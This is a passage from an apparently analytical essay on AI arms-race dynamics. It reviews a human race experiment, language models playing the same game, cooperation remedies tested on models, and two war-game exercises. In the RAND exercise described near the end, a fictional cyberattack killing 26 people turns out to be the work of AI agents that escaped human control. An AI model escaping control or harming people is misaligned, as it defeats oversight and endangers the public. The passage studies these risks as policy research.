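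A single round of this game is a Deadlock, but the risk can make the whole race a different game. If each player commits to being always safe or always unsafe for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, the experiment's payoffs give the games and trust thresholds in the table below. The last column shows how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
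|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deadlock | none | 64% |
| 60% | Stag Hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | Stag Hunt | 3% | 56% |

In theory, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent should make a large difference, because a player then needs hardly any trust to prefer safety. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe choices. Both failed, and the higher risk made no measurable difference. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in a 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later, than in the other two.

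Players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which may explain part of this result. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, even in the 90 per cent treatment. But the average participant chose the unsafe option far more often than once per race.

The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, done because the planned tests failed. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. For someone who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time, that means doing so 70 per cent of the time. Another regression gives each pair its own baseline. Its estimated effect is less than half as large as the comparable estimate without those baselines, and narrowly misses statistical significance.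 Some of the apparent reaction to the opponent may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices. By contrast, the estimates for players who had just been unsafe suggest that those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers also warn that these associations do not show that one move caused the next.

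If people do react to a rival's last move, the reaction may be too weak to deter a breach. In the running example, with a disaster cost, *c*, of 1 and played as an ordinary repeated game in which no one wins for good, a country gains 0.6 by racing against a restrained rival. If this raises the rival's chance of racing in the next round by 20 percentage points, the country loses at most 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52 in that round, which is less than it gained. If the rival were certain to retaliate, as the grim trigger assumes, the loss could be as high as 2.6, but participants seem to have retaliated only some of the time.

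### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In each round, the companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and each safe company pays 1 for its precautions. With two companies, this rule gives the same payoffs as the human experiment, from 0.6 for the only safe company to 2.4 for the only unsafe one, and the random ending after round five is also the same.

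Seven models played the two-company version against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 22 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent.

The models also responded to risk in different ways. GPT-5-nano was unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every choice at low risk and almost none at high risk, which is much closer to the predictions in the table above than human behaviour is. But a model playing against its own copy faces a rival that tends to reason as it does, an advantage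 that governments do not have.

An average can also hide how varied the players are. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A simulation in which one model plays every government could therefore make a race look more predictable than it is.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time.

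The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe choices.

### Three to five companies

Safety is less rewarding in this game when there are more than two companies. If all are safe, three companies earn 0.33 each per round, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2 each. They also split the final prize more ways. If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, all being safe is an equilibrium only if the maximum risk is above about 52 per cent with two companies, 69 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. Adding a third company therefore removes the safe equilibrium in the 60 per cent treatment.

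Pham and colleagues tested these larger races on only two models, both small ones from OpenAI, with ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. The largest change was in GPT-5.4-nano, which went from about 55 per cent unsafe with two companies to 84 per cent with three. The theory predicts an increase, but the two sets of races were not matched. Pham and colleagues warn that adding a company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions, so they do not claim to have isolated the effect of group size. GPT-5.4-nano was also about as unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, where the safe equilibrium exists at every group size, as at 60 per cent, where it does not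 exist with three or more companies.

Position in the race mattered for one of the models, GPT-5-nano. Without any description of its executive, it was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because a company that is often unsafe moves faster and so tends to end up in front. Any attempt to measure the effect of a lead in the human experiment has the same problem, because unsafe choices can also affect who leads.

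### Which remedies work best?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of helping selfish players cooperate. They told six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player contest over a public good, and two others in which selfish reasoning leads to a poor result. The remedies were:

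- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80 per cent probability after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players can see how their new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has done the same.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

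In the last two cases, the models themselves proposed the mediator's plan or the contract and voted on the proposals. The next table shows what share of the gain from full cooperation the players achieved. A score of 0 per cent means they did no better than if everyone had acted selfishly. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common.

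| Remedy | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four remedies can support full cooperation, so theory alone is not enough to choose between them. The remedies differed widely in the experiment, but the figure for repetition has a margin of about 14 points either way, so its gap from mediation is uncertain. More information did not always help, as models cooperated less when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

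The ranking is less encouraging for states, because the two best remedies, contracts and mediation, depend on powers that nobody has over governments. Tewolde and colleagues assume that players always honour contracts they have accepted. Their mediator makes the players' choices for them, as if the United States and China had handed their AI programmes to a joint agency, which is far more than a diplomat who arranges talks can do. Repetition requires no outside authority, so its 59 per cent is the most relevant result. The 99 per cent after selection depends on less successful players dropping out, which great powers rarely do. No player in this experiment can end the game by winning it, so the result does not show how a pact would fare if a cheater might reach AGI first.

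### Races around a table

War games offer a richer setting than experiments but don't control the payoffs. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

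Each game had four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies. Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five games took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Each turn, teams chose policies and divided their research effort, and they could keep some of these decisions secret.

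In most games, the two governments competed by supporting companies with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, they ended up competing directly, often by taking over companies or bringing them into a public–private partnership. The Chinese company and government tended to act as a single player, while American companies more often pursued their own aims, sometimes in secret. Treating a country as one decision-maker therefore suited China better than the United States in these games.

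Negotiations often began only when the most powerful AI was close, which left the two governments little time, and they usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they signed a hurried agreement, a team often broke it, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed in the last minutes of the game. The facilitator sometimes asked each party to a treaty in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Better outcomes came from recognising the danger early, building trust over several years of game time and agreeing on strict verification.

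Two other results bear on the case for restraint. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader, as Katzke and Futerman fear. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

The format may have contributed to these failures. A workshop ends at a set time, and players who can see the last turn coming have little to lose by breaking a promise, as backward induction predicts. The rules also gave each team its own conditions for victory. Real governments would live with the consequences for longer and would not know when their dealings with each other would end.

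*Intelligence Rising* offers a little evidence about third actors. In early versions, before the 43 games, the designers tried adding teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it directly. These teams had few options and rarely changed the outcome. But in around a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan because of Taiwan's chip factories, and the loss of chips slowed American companies without stopping them. Taiwan had no team of its own, so nobody could test what a supplier might achieve by making deliveries conditional on restraint.

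Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit their method has serious limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases such as "most games" are based largely on memory. The game is also meant to teach people about AI risks, which may affect the stories facilitators tell during play.

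### When nobody knows who attacked

A newer exercise adds uncertainty about who is responsible for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts. They played senior advisers to the president after a fictional cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

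At first the players did not know who was behind the attack, and what they wanted to do about China depended on whom they blamed:

- If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition.
- If it was an AI system that had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

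The players considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. In the second half of the exercise, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. If the US government had already chosen confrontation, it would by then have damaged its relationship with China, the one it needed most.

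This is a practical example of the problem of identifying a cheater among several suspects. An unknown attacker can turn two partners in an AI pact against each other even if both have kept their word. Players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. The exercise had no team for China or any third country, so it cannot show whether China would have cooperated or whether a neutral investigator could have calmed both sides.

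### How much carries over to governments?

The race experiment with human participants is the best controlled of these studies, but people could earn a bonus of at most £5 and had two minutes for each decision. A government choosing an AI policy would have months, expert advice and far more to lose, so it might respond to a change in risk that people in an online study overlooked. It might also be slower to forgive or change course, because ministries, legislators and companies all have a say. None of the experiments tests this kind of group decision, and most teams in *Intelligence Rising* had only two or three people.

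The experiment's payoffs also differ from those of a real race. One player's setback does not harm the other, whereas most models of AI competition include a disaster that hurts everyone. If a setback to either player had wiped out both players' earnings, the trust threshold at a maximum risk of 60 per cent would have fallen from 68 to 46 per cent, because matching a rival's unsafe play would add to the danger. In theory, the experiment therefore discourages restraint more than a race with a shared disaster would.

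The exact rates of unsafe behaviour are unlikely to carry over to governments. The language models' rates are even less likely to, because one sentence of instruction can change them completely. The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* notes that researchers often find similar strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so the idea does not depend on one exploratory analysis.

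Participants were about as likely to choose the unsafe option at a maximum risk of 60 per cent as at 90 per cent, but less likely to choose it after seeing their rival choose safety. If governments behave the same way, Aldana's proposal to change the game by raising awareness of the danger could achieve less than the formulas suggest. A government that wanted to slow a race might then do better to make its own restraint visible than to publish another warning.
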